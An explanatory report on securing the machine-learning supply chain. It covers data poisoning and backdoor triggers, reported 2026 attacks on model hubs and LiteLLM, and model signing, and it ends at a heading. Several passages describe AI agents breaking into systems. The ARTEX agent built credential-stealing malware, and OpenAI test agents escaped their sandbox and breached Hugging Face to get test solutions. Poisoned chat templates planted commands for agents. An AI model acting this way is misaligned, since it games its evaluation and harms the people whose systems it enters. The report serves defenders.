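# Securing the Machine-Learning Supply Chain: Provenance Records, Watermarks and Tamper Detection

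## How a machine-learning pipeline works and where it can be tampered with

A machine-learning model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the code and settings that use them to produce answers. Few organisations make all of this themselves. They gather text and images from the web, start from a model that someone else trained, and run everything on open-source software maintained by outsiders. The datasets, files, programs and people behind a finished system make up its supply chain, and anyone who can alter one part of it may be able to change what the system does.

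*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. These projects depend on 11,508 packages, which bring the total to about 392 million lines of code. For every line of code an operator chooses, the dependencies add nearly four more.

Defences fall into three groups. Publishers can sign records of where each file came from. Owners can hide a signal, called a watermark, in a model or dataset and look for it later in a suspicious copy. People who train or deploy models can add checks that block files without the right record. What each defence can do depends on where in the process somebody interferes.

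### One model from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose language model and publishes its weights. A software firm adapts the model to answer questions about insurance claims. A volunteer compresses the adapted version to run on an ordinary computer, and an insurer downloads and uses the result. These four parties may never have spoken to each other. Each dataset, set of weights, configuration file or software package that passes between them is called an artifact. Engineers call the practice of automating these steps MLOps.

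The laboratory begins by collecting data, mostly from the public web. An attacker can tamper with this data without access to the laboratory, by changing a page that its crawler will visit. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later downloaders receive from that address. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite this weakness as one reason to authenticate datasets. Poisoning means inserting or changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker might post hundreds of forum comments that call one brand of smoke alarm unsafe, and the laboratory's data team would have to notice them among billions of documents. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance that security agencies of eight countries issued in March 2026, warns that poisoning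 is hard to detect because the datasets are so large, and harder still when the data was already bad at its source.

Poisoning can make a model worse in general, or it can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the simple example of a small model that names capital cities correctly unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

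The next stage is pretraining. The laboratory runs a learning algorithm over the data, often for weeks, adjusting the weights until the model predicts text well. An attacker could change the training code, one of the many libraries it depends on, the random numbers that the algorithm starts from, or a saved copy of the weights, but would have to be an insider or break in. Only the laboratory could notice, since nobody outside sees the run.

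The software firm then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset, say ten thousand questions about claims with good answers. It may adjust all the weights or train a small add-on, called an adapter, that works only with the exact base model it was made for. The firm can look through its own examples but can do much less about the base model, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an attacker can plant a backdoor there before fine-tuning starts. If a developer merges several models by averaging their weights, each one is another possible source of tampering.

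Fine-tuning can be tampered with at more than one point. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language-model system into 32 stages, starting a new one wherever there is a material change in who has access, which files are exposed or how people reach them. Writing example answers and ranking answers by preference are therefore separate stages. The people who curate the examples could corrupt the first, and the people who judge the rankings could corrupt the second.

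The volunteer quantizes the model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it needs less memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and at about 4 bits it takes up roughly 4. The volunteer could publish a file that is not an honest compression of the firm's model. Batzolis and colleagues also mention a worse case, in which a model looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once somebody quantizes it. To catch a dishonest volunteer, the insurer would have to repeat the quantization and compare the two files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found none that recorded everything needed for this check, though that does not mean anybody tampered with the files.

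An attacker targeting a model hub such as Hugging Face could steal a publisher's account, upload a model under a confusingly similar name, or break into the hub itself. The attacker could also leave the weights unchanged and add malicious code that runs when the file is loaded. The hub's scanners may catch the code, but they can't tell whether the weights are the ones the publisher meant to release. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that nothing on the hubs indicates whether an upload matches what came out of training.

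Finally, the insurer downloads the file and deploys it. Somebody could swap the file in transit or, months later, on the insurer's own disk. The insurer also deploys other artifacts with the model, such as the template that wraps each customer's question and the code that passes it on. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a benign model, pairs it with altered wrapper code and metadata, and uploads the bundle again. This changes the behaviour but leaves every weight intact, so checking the weights alone would not reveal the tampering. The insurer's engineers would have to notice it. They also bear the consequences of everything done at earlier stages, which they know least about.

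If Batzolis and colleagues are right, regulation does little to correct that imbalance. They sorted the provisions of the EU's AI Act and two other governance frameworks by stage, and found that requirements for documentation and logging cluster around distribution and use, long after the data and training method are chosen. Their scheme synthesizes existing documents and includes no measurements, but the pattern fits the example, where the paperwork is concentrated at the insurer's end.

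### Hashes, signatures, records and marks

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The insurer can compute the hash of its download and compare it with the one on the firm's website. Hashing is quick for ordinary files but slower for models. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model of about 1.6 billion parameters and small by current standards, took up to 26 seconds on a conventional processor. That delay is a nuisance for anyone who wants to check a model before every use, so they moved the work to graphics processors.

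A signature is a value made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed an artifact and that the artifact has not changed since. If the firm signs its model, the insurer can confirm that the firm signed exactly this file, even if the copy came from somewhere else.

A provenance record is a statement of where an artifact came from and which steps and inputs produced it. The volunteer's record might read, "This file is the output of quantizer version 3.1, run on weights with the following hash." A provenance record becomes an attestation when the person, system or hardware that carried out the step signs it.

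All of these are kept alongside the model, and a thief can delete them. A watermark, by contrast, is a signal that the owner deliberately embeds in the model, dataset or output itself and can later detect with a secret key. For example, the laboratory might slightly change a few thousand weights, in positions only it knows, so that their signs encode a serial number. A fingerprint is a set of queries and expected responses that identifies a particular model, such as a nonsense question to which only the laboratory's model replies "marmalade". Some fingerprints are natural quirks of the model, but the owner has to plant others. A planted fingerprint has a trigger and a response, as a backdoor does, but differs in what the response does and who wanted it there.

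A hash is useful for detecting alteration because it changes if the model is altered even slightly. A watermark that is still present is no evidence that the model is unaltered, because a watermark is useful only if it survives alteration, including fine-tuning, quantization and deliberate attempts to remove it.

### Four questions that people confuse

Whether a file has changed, who made it, how it was made and whether it is safe are separate questions. A "verified" badge does not answer all four, because each needs its own defence, and each answer leaves some uncertainty.

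| Question | Defence that addresses it | What a good answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Has the file changed? | A hash from a trustworthy place, or a signature | Anything that went wrong before the publisher computed the hash |
| Who made it? | A signature; for a copy without one, a watermark or fingerprint | Whether the maker was honest, and who altered the copy since |
| How was it made? | A provenance record, preferably an attestation; repeating the step where possible | Whether the recorded data and code were harmless |
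| Is it safe? | Testing, searching for backdoors, monitoring in use | Behaviour that no test happened to set off |

The first question is the easiest to answer, but its answer gives the least assurance. NCSC New Zealand points out that hashes and signatures only check data against its source, so they miss any change made before publication. If the laboratory trained the model on poisoned text, the insurer can receive an exact copy that is still poisoned.

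A signature may not settle the second question, because it identifies the signer, who may not be the person whose work matters. Liu and Tsai consider a volunteer who quantizes a laboratory's model dishonestly. The laboratory's signature covers the original weights but not the volunteer's file. The volunteer can validly sign that file too, but neither signature links the two files. Because almost anyone can open an account and sign something, users must also decide in advance whose signature they expect, as Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, explains in its instructions.

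A good answer to the third question would close that gap, but a record can be accurate even when the process it describes is bad. SLSA, a widely known specification of graded security practices for building software, explicitly does not address organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. Cesarano and Monperrus add the case of an attacker who has broken into an honest laboratory's training cluster. The cluster keeps signing attestations as usual, so the backdoored model has valid ones.

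The first three questions are still worth asking. A signed, unbroken chain rules out an intruder at the hub or on the network, leaving a short list of parties who could have done the damage. It also lets everyone downstream identify which models to withdraw when a dataset turns out to be bad. But it cannot clear the parties on the list, which requires examining the model itself.

### Why models are harder to inspect than source code

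If a programmer hides a rule in source code that says "when the question starts with *Quartz ledger*, agree with the user", a reviewer can find the line. In a trained model, the same rule is spread over a great many numbers without names or comments. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and templates, from trained artifacts because one can work out the behaviour of only the symbolic ones by reading them.

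The usual fallback for checking software is to rebuild it. Anyone can compile the published source again and compare hashes, and Liu and Tsai note that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, pass such a test. This does not work for training, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding errors. Over millions of steps, two untampered runs on the same machines diverge, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

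The remaining option is to search the finished model for signs of a backdoor, which has had mixed results. The US intelligence community's research agency ran a programme on this from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concluded that statistical analysis of weights is fast but performs much worse on large models. Working backwards to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour was more effective but required a lot of computation. Even after finding a backdoor, nobody could remove it and be certain that the model was clean.

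Newer methods have improved on this in places. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to leak the examples that taught them the backdoor. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and may miss triggers that an owner planted as a fingerprint. Vaguer triggers are also a problem for the general approach of looking for leaked examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the researchers planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. They then drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor.

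Khilar's result from November 2026 is a limited exception to the claim that nobody can read weights. Khilar compared a suspect model with its trusted base and a handful of clean fine-tunes, without running the suspect, and identified a word fragment of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. But these were small models, under a billion parameters, doing a toy task. When Khilar played an attacker who knew the method and trained against it, the method failed on all eight models while the backdoor still worked perfectly. Comparing weights this way can therefore expose a careless attacker, which is useful but much less than a code review offers.

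*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot feasibly be detected. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can return a model that passes every accuracy test but approves any applicant who changes a few digits of the requested amount in a secret way. The company can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. For certain simple kinds of network, no efficient test can tell the two versions apart even with access to all the weights and training data, and the company need only tamper with the random numbers used to start training. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

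How much this matters for large language models is unsettled. The stronger proof does not cover them, and Khilar observes that such proofs assume an attacker who builds the weights, whereas one who can only add poisoned data may be unable to hide the tampering so well. The main concern is then whoever trains the model. Inspection cannot guarantee finding that trainer's tampering, so security depends more on knowing who trained the model and how.

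### Kinds of evidence

Claims about these defences rest on different kinds of evidence. Reports of attacks show that attacks have happened, but they are a poor guide to how often, because unnoticed attacks go unreported. Analysis of a design, like Liu and Tsai's argument about the two signatures, can show what a scheme fails to cover even when everyone uses it correctly, but not whether anyone does. Finding that out requires surveys of public repositories, which count what publishers actually sign and record. These surveys describe only the repositories sampled, usually the popular ones, on the date of the count.

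Controlled experiments are the main source of evidence on watermarks and backdoors. Researchers plant a watermark or a backdoor trigger themselves, so they know the right answer, and then measure how often a detector finds it and how often it raises a false alarm. The weakness of these experiments is that the simulated attacker is only as clever as the researchers make it. Khilar's method, for example, looked excellent until Khilar tried to defeat it. Mathematical results avoid this problem by covering every attacker within stated limits, such as all those with a feasible amount of computing time. But a proof holds only for its mathematical model and assumptions, and a working language model may not fit either.

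## Reported attacks on model hubs and AI software packages

In most of the attacks that researchers and companies reported in 2026, attackers put harmful code or instructions into the files that accompany a model's weights, or into the software that runs models, rather than changing the weights themselves. These reports don't show that backdoored weights are rare, because victims of a backdoor are less likely to notice and report it than victims of a stolen password.

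Many of the reports come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to exaggerate threats. But these companies usually publish enough technical detail, such as the hashes of malicious files, for others to check the main facts.

### Uploads from unknown accounts

Anyone can open an account on a model hub, and some attackers needed little else. In September 2026, somebody started uploading programs to Hugging Face under names that suggested small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. Instead of a model, the most popular one contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's processors to earn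 money for the attacker. Some versions also let the attacker control the machine remotely.

By 28 October that one repository had 28,412 downloads. Pluto warns that this is not a count of infected servers, because one server can fetch the same file many times. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which also suggests fewer victims. Pluto's researchers saw nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

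The script could run only if the user had turned on a setting that lets models run their own Python code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, treat such code as a critical security concern for model hubs. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, describes a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that allowed a malicious model to run its code even when the setting was off. Pluto disclosed the flaw in June.

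Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not flag the fake Qwen2 repository. They checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python code did. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A user who accepted only models with Alibaba's signature would have rejected the fakes.

On 24 November an AI agent attempted a similar attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation by JFrog, a software-security company whose scanner is among those Hugging Face uses. The agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool running on the language model GPT-5.4. It published a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded them. Fourteen seconds after the upload, ARTEX tested the files on its own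 machine, and they sent its keys and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them.

The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently as experiments. Five hours after its first attempt, it published another fake model, which contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. A scanner that focuses on weight files would have had nothing to examine in the model without weights, but refusing to run code from unknown models would have blocked it too.

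### A model that became dangerous after upload

Two days later a security researcher who publishes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by 27 November. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the figure doesn't support the title's claim about the number of victims. All five models used GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers.

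The attackers used the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text a model receives. The template's additions never appear in the chat window, so the user has no reason to suspect them. In three of the models, a common phrase in the user's message made the template add a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a program. This could work only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands. A sensible precaution is to withhold that permission or replace the template with a reviewed one.

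The other two models came from an account named Mir2k. Each file contained a Windows program that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. The program sat in a part of the file that software for running models ignores, so loading the model did not start it. Mir2k later changed the templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would start the hidden program.

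ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty placeholders named after models that were expected soon. The other two were real uploads, and their templates were clean until Mir2k replaced them on 26 November. An engineer who checked the templates the day before would have found nothing wrong.

This is the case for pinning, which means telling software to fetch one exact version of an artifact, identified by its hash or revision number, and to refuse any other. Suppose a firm had reviewed and approved one of Mir2k's models on 25 November. If its computers always fetched the latest version, they would have picked up the armed template a day later without anybody deciding to change anything. Pinning the reviewed version would have kept the new template out.

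Pinning has limits even in this example. The approved file already contained the Windows program, although nothing in it yet prompted the user to start it. Anyone who first downloaded the model on 27 November could have pinned the version that did prompt the user. A signature would not have distinguished the two versions, because the same account made both and could have signed both.

Antivirus programs and Hugging Face's scanners raised no alert on the live files. Düzgün found them with a purpose-built tool that reads templates and looks for leftover data without running anything. A stricter file format such as Safetensors would also have helped, because its usual loader rejects files with leftover data.

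Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files on Ollama, another model-sharing service, where the page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified the file without opening it, because its hash matched the one Düzgün had published. Hash matching works very well for identifying copies of a malicious file, but only after somebody has found the first one.

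A search of 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000, but this rate is not the chance of encountering malware on the site. According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so the rate among those was about one in 45,000. The search was for poisoned templates and hidden programs, and would not have revealed a backdoor in the weights. It also could not count repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the 13 from the ARTEX account.

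### Malware in a genuine release

Users could have avoided all of these uploads by staying with publishers they knew, but that would not have protected them from the October attack on LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets developers reach more than 100 language-model services through one interface. A LiteLLM server often stores the access keys for all of those services, which makes it an attractive target. On 21 October the project's official version 1.107.0 contained code that stole such keys and other credentials. The code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if the program being run did not use LiteLLM.

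*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's own account of the attack. On 27 May an employee accidentally published a file containing an internal tool's master key. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token, a stored credential that lets software act as a particular user. This token belonged to the owner of all LiteLLM's repositories on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers as well.

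The attacker then tried to make LiteLLM's release system take its code from a different repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get bug fixes out faster, so one engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had the tokens to do both. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

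LiteLLM learned of the malicious release a little over an hour after it appeared, and about 25 minutes later froze it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. The package had been there for less than two hours. In that time it had about 49,000 downloads, according to a figure from the security company Wiz that Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October.

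LiteLLM's real release system built, signed and published the package. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the signature and apparent origin therefore looked correct. Cesarano and Monperrus had warned that a compromised training cluster would keep producing valid attestations, and the same thing happened here with ordinary software.

Rebuilding the package from the official source could also have exposed the malware. The source code marked as version 1.107.0 in LiteLLM's official repository was clean, and the malicious code came from a repository with almost the same name, so the rebuilt package would have differed from the one on PyPI. A provenance record naming the source repository could have helped too if someone had compared that name with the expected one character by character, but few users would have made either check within two hours.

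Pinning was more practical. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the machine-learning library PyTorch, notes that the people at risk on PyPI were those who installed LiteLLM during the attack without pinning its version. Cornelißen recommends pinned hashes and suggests waiting a few days before putting any new release into production. Waiting would have worked here because LiteLLM found the problem quickly. But it delays urgent security fixes and depends on others installing the release first and noticing the problem.

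LiteLLM had already been attacked in March, when attackers published malicious versions using a token they had stolen through Trivy, a tool for finding security flaws. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that those releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. LiteLLM responded by moving its releases to a separate repository with tighter rules. These rules delayed the October attacker, who eventually overrode them with the owner's token.

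In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a component that PyTorch's nightly test builds needed, and many people who installed those builds received the attacker's version. In December 2024, an attacker abused the automated release process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, so that official releases installed a cryptocurrency miner.

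### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that they got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited flaws in the processing software to run code on the hub's servers. The intruders then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not whose they were.

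On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could exploit software flaws. For the test, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters it uses in its products. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and tried to get them. To reach the internet, they first exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied software packages to their test environment.

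Arntz (2026), in *The AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face is a warning*, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days. The agent count comes from METR and Redwood Research, two AI-safety organisations whose researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

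People who download models need to know whether the agents changed any. Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger statement about its own published packages and container images, which it said it had "verified clean". A company can compare its own software with known good copies, but it does not know what every outside publisher's model should contain. If those publishers had signed their models, anyone could have checked a download without relying on the hub.

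There is no particular reason to think the agents altered hosted files. OpenAI says they were looking for test answers, and its updates up to 29 July mention no altered models or datasets. But Arntz lists probing the supply chain among their actions, so it was reasonable to worry that they had.

A signature on the malicious dataset would not have kept the agents out, but keeping the servers that process uploads away from valuable credentials would have limited the damage. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws much the same lesson and considers it an old one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its products, which were off at the time, would have detected the attack as unsafe, though this is the company's judgement of its own guardrails.

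### Which defences fit which entry points

These cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. Pluto found the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. JFrog learned who had built the fake Llama model because the agent that built it also stole from itself. An attacker who made neither mistake might still be active. The cases still show which defences would have mattered at each entry point.

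| Entry point | 2026 example | Signature from the expected publisher | Pinned version | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's upload under a familiar name | Fake Qwen2 models; ARTEX agent's models | Excludes the fake, if the real publisher signs and users insist on it | No help on a first download | Refusing to run a model's own code; hub scanners missed the main Qwen2 fake and the weightless ARTEX one |
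| Hidden orders to AI agents in a template | Three GGUF models | No help if users trust the uploader | No help on a first download | Reviewing the template; denying agents permission to run commands |
| Harmful change to an existing upload | Mir2k models | No help, since the same account made both versions | Blocks the change for those who pinned earlier | A purpose-built scan found the hidden program; antivirus did not |
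| Stolen access to a real release system | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | No help, since the real system signed the malware | Protects those who stay on an earlier version | Rebuilding from the official source; waiting before updating |
| Malicious dataset that a hub processes | Hugging Face breach | Does not stop the break-in, but would expose altered copies of signed models | Would expose changes to versions pinned by hash | Isolating the servers that process uploads |

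## What a signature on a model proves

Models are awkward to sign because most are folders of weights, settings and templates that have to match. A publisher could sign each file separately, but users would then have to fetch and check several signatures, and might combine validly signed files from different releases. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, announced OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard way to sign the whole folder at once. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, explains the reasons for the format's design.

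### A signed model with three files

Suppose the software firm that adapted a model for insurance claims publishes it as three files: the weights, the settings and the chat template. The firm's signing program computes a hash of each file, for example with SHA-256, which produces 256 bits however large the file is. The program lists the file names and hashes in a document called a manifest and signs it with the firm's private key. It then saves the manifest and signature in a fourth file. CoSAI prefers a separate file because storing the signature inside the model would mean adapting every model format, and new formats keep appearing.

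The insurer downloads all four files. Its checking program uses the firm's public key to confirm that the firm signed this manifest, then hashes the three model files again and compares the results. Suppose somebody has changed one byte of the template, so that it tells the model to refer claims to a human above £9,000 instead of £5,000. With made-up hashes, shortened to four characters, the comparison would look like this:

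| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the insurer's copy | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9f2c | 9f2c | Yes |
| Settings | 41d7 | 41d7 | Yes |
| Chat template | c08e | 6b15 | No |

If one file's hash doesn't match, the whole model fails the check. An altered file has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing the original SHA-256 hash by luck, and nobody has published a practical way to construct such a file.

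The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but the firm's signature covers the manifest and would no longer match it. The attacker could then sign the new manifest with another key, which would deceive an insurer that accepts any valid signature rather than only the firm's. The attacker could also delete the signature, and an insurer that does not require signatures would not notice.

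CoSAI notes that users can check just the files they need, which saves time when a hub offers the same weights in several formats. But in this example, an insurer that checked only the weights would miss the altered template. An attacker might also add a file not listed in the manifest, and CoSAI suggests that hubs reject such uploads.

### Long-held keys and keyless signing

The firm in this example keeps its private key, perhaps for years. It also publishes a certificate, a signed document linking the matching public key to the firm's name. Anyone who steals the private key can sign altered models as the firm until the firm finds out and gets its users to stop trusting the certificate.

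Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default for machine learning. The signing program still uses a private key, but it makes a new key pair for each model, so nobody has to store one. An employee logs in with an existing account, or the training system uses its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority checks that identity and issues a certificate linking it to the new public key. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. After signing, the program discards the private key so that nobody can steal it later.

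Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can check and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed as new ones are added. The insurer may download the model a year after the certificate expired, so it needs the log entry to confirm that the firm signed while the certificate was valid. The publisher stores proof of this entry beside the model.

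The firm can also search the log for signatures it did not authorise. If a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name, the log preserves public evidence, but this helps only if somebody at the firm looks for it. Sigstore presents the search as a way to keep insiders from releasing such models, though the log cannot prevent them from signing.

Keyless signing replaces the risk of a stolen key with the risk of a stolen login. The LiteLLM attacker had a working token for eleven days before publishing the malicious release. An attacker with similar control of a signing account could request a new certificate for every malicious model until the firm locked them out. A copied long-held key would still work after the lockout, and the thief could sign with it in private, whereas each keyless signature would appear in the log.

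With a long-held key, users do not have to rely on Sigstore's certificate authority, its log or an outside login service. OMS supports both methods, and an organisation can also run a private copy of Sigstore.

### Signing at NVIDIA and Kaggle

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company uses its own key to sign each model just before publication, and that users check the signature with NVIDIA's public certificate.

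NVIDIA illustrates the catalogue's "Signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature proves that NVIDIA published these files, but not that they match what Meta released. NVIDIA signs its own models after it has trained, optimised and packaged them. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and considers it worthwhile to sign at both points.

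NVIDIA also tells users to download the certificate from NGC's servers. An intruder who controlled those servers might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, so that the check would still succeed. A user who had saved the genuine certificate earlier could still detect the change.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google's open-source security team tried on Kaggle, Google's model hub. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, using Sigstore and the uploader's Kaggle account. Authors upload models as before, and Kaggle displays the result of the signature check.

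This makes signing effortless, but it would have done little against some of the attacks on Hugging Face. The hub would have signed both versions of Mir2k's models and the fake Qwen2 models in the names of the accounts that uploaded them. OpenSSF writes that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor, but this is true only of users who read the account name and know which one Meta uses.

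Automatic signing also weakens the protection against a breach of the hub. CoSAI claims that model signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model. This is reasonable if the publisher signs before uploading and users know which identity to expect. But in the Kaggle prototype, the hub verifies the uploader's identity and signs the model. An intruder who controlled both functions could sign altered models as any user, and the transparency log would help only if somebody noticed the extra entries.

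### The cost of hashing large models

CoSAI recommends checking a model straight after download and again just before loading it. The manifest is short and quick to sign, so the time each check takes depends mainly on hashing the files.

Gan and Ghodsi took 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, the largest model they tested, on a conventional processor. That is about 250 megabytes per second if each weight took up four bytes. At this speed, hashing the 131-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue would take about nine minutes, and hashing a two-terabyte model would take more than two hours. These estimates are pessimistic because they are based on the slowest hashing method. CoSAI also recommends hashing files in parallel and splitting the largest ones into portions.

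Gan and Ghodsi's own system, Sentry, divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and uses a graphics processor to hash many blocks at once. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. The hashes form a Merkle tree. If each weight again takes four bytes, GPT2-XL has about 780,000 blocks and needs 20 rounds of pairing.

Sentry was up to 269 times faster than a conventional processor when using the SHA-3 hashing method. With SHA-256, it was 1.1 to 30 times faster, because modern conventional processors have special instructions that speed up SHA-256. Publishers who use SHA-256 with OMS can expect the smaller gain.

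A Merkle tree produces a different value from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the publisher and user must agree on the method. Sentry hashes the weights as they enter the graphics processor's memory, so it would detect a swap made on the insurer's disk after an earlier check. It would not detect the altered template, because the template is not part of the weights.

For datasets, Sentry hashes each example separately and adds the hashes. The total is the same in any order, which is useful because training programs usually shuffle their data. A publisher who removes one example can subtract its hash instead of rehashing the rest. Gan and Ghodsi report that authenticating datasets this way was up to 180 times faster than on a conventional processor.

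### Valid signatures and untrustworthy models

CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It recommends treating every signed statement as a claim by a particular person or organisation. Users decide whether to trust the signer, then check the signature, and trust the signer less if the claim turns out to be false. If a laboratory signs a model's score on a safety test, for example, nobody can alter the score unnoticed, but the laboratory might have measured it badly or lied.

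The insurer also has to check who signed the model. To verify a keyless signature, it enters the identity it expects and the login service that should have confirmed that identity. The service matters because two services could each confirm an account with the same name. If the insurer copies the expected identity from the model's download page, an attacker who created the page can list their own identity there, and their signature will pass the check. The insurer should get the identity from the firm's own website or contract and read it carefully, since the LiteLLM attacker used a repository name almost identical to the real one.

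A signature also has no effect if nobody checks it, and most people who download a model have no reason to think of checking. CoSAI therefore recommends that organisations set rules for which signers they accept and check every model against those rules. The rules can also cover things other than signatures, such as refusing models in the pickle format, which can run code when loaded. Signing is more useful when more publishers do it, since an insurer that rejects unsigned models can use only the signed ones.

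CoSAI lists intellectual property protection among the benefits of signing. If a company signs everything it makes, nobody else can easily pass off a model as that company's work. But signing does not help against a thief who deletes the signature and claims the model as their own.

### Could an attacker forge a signature?

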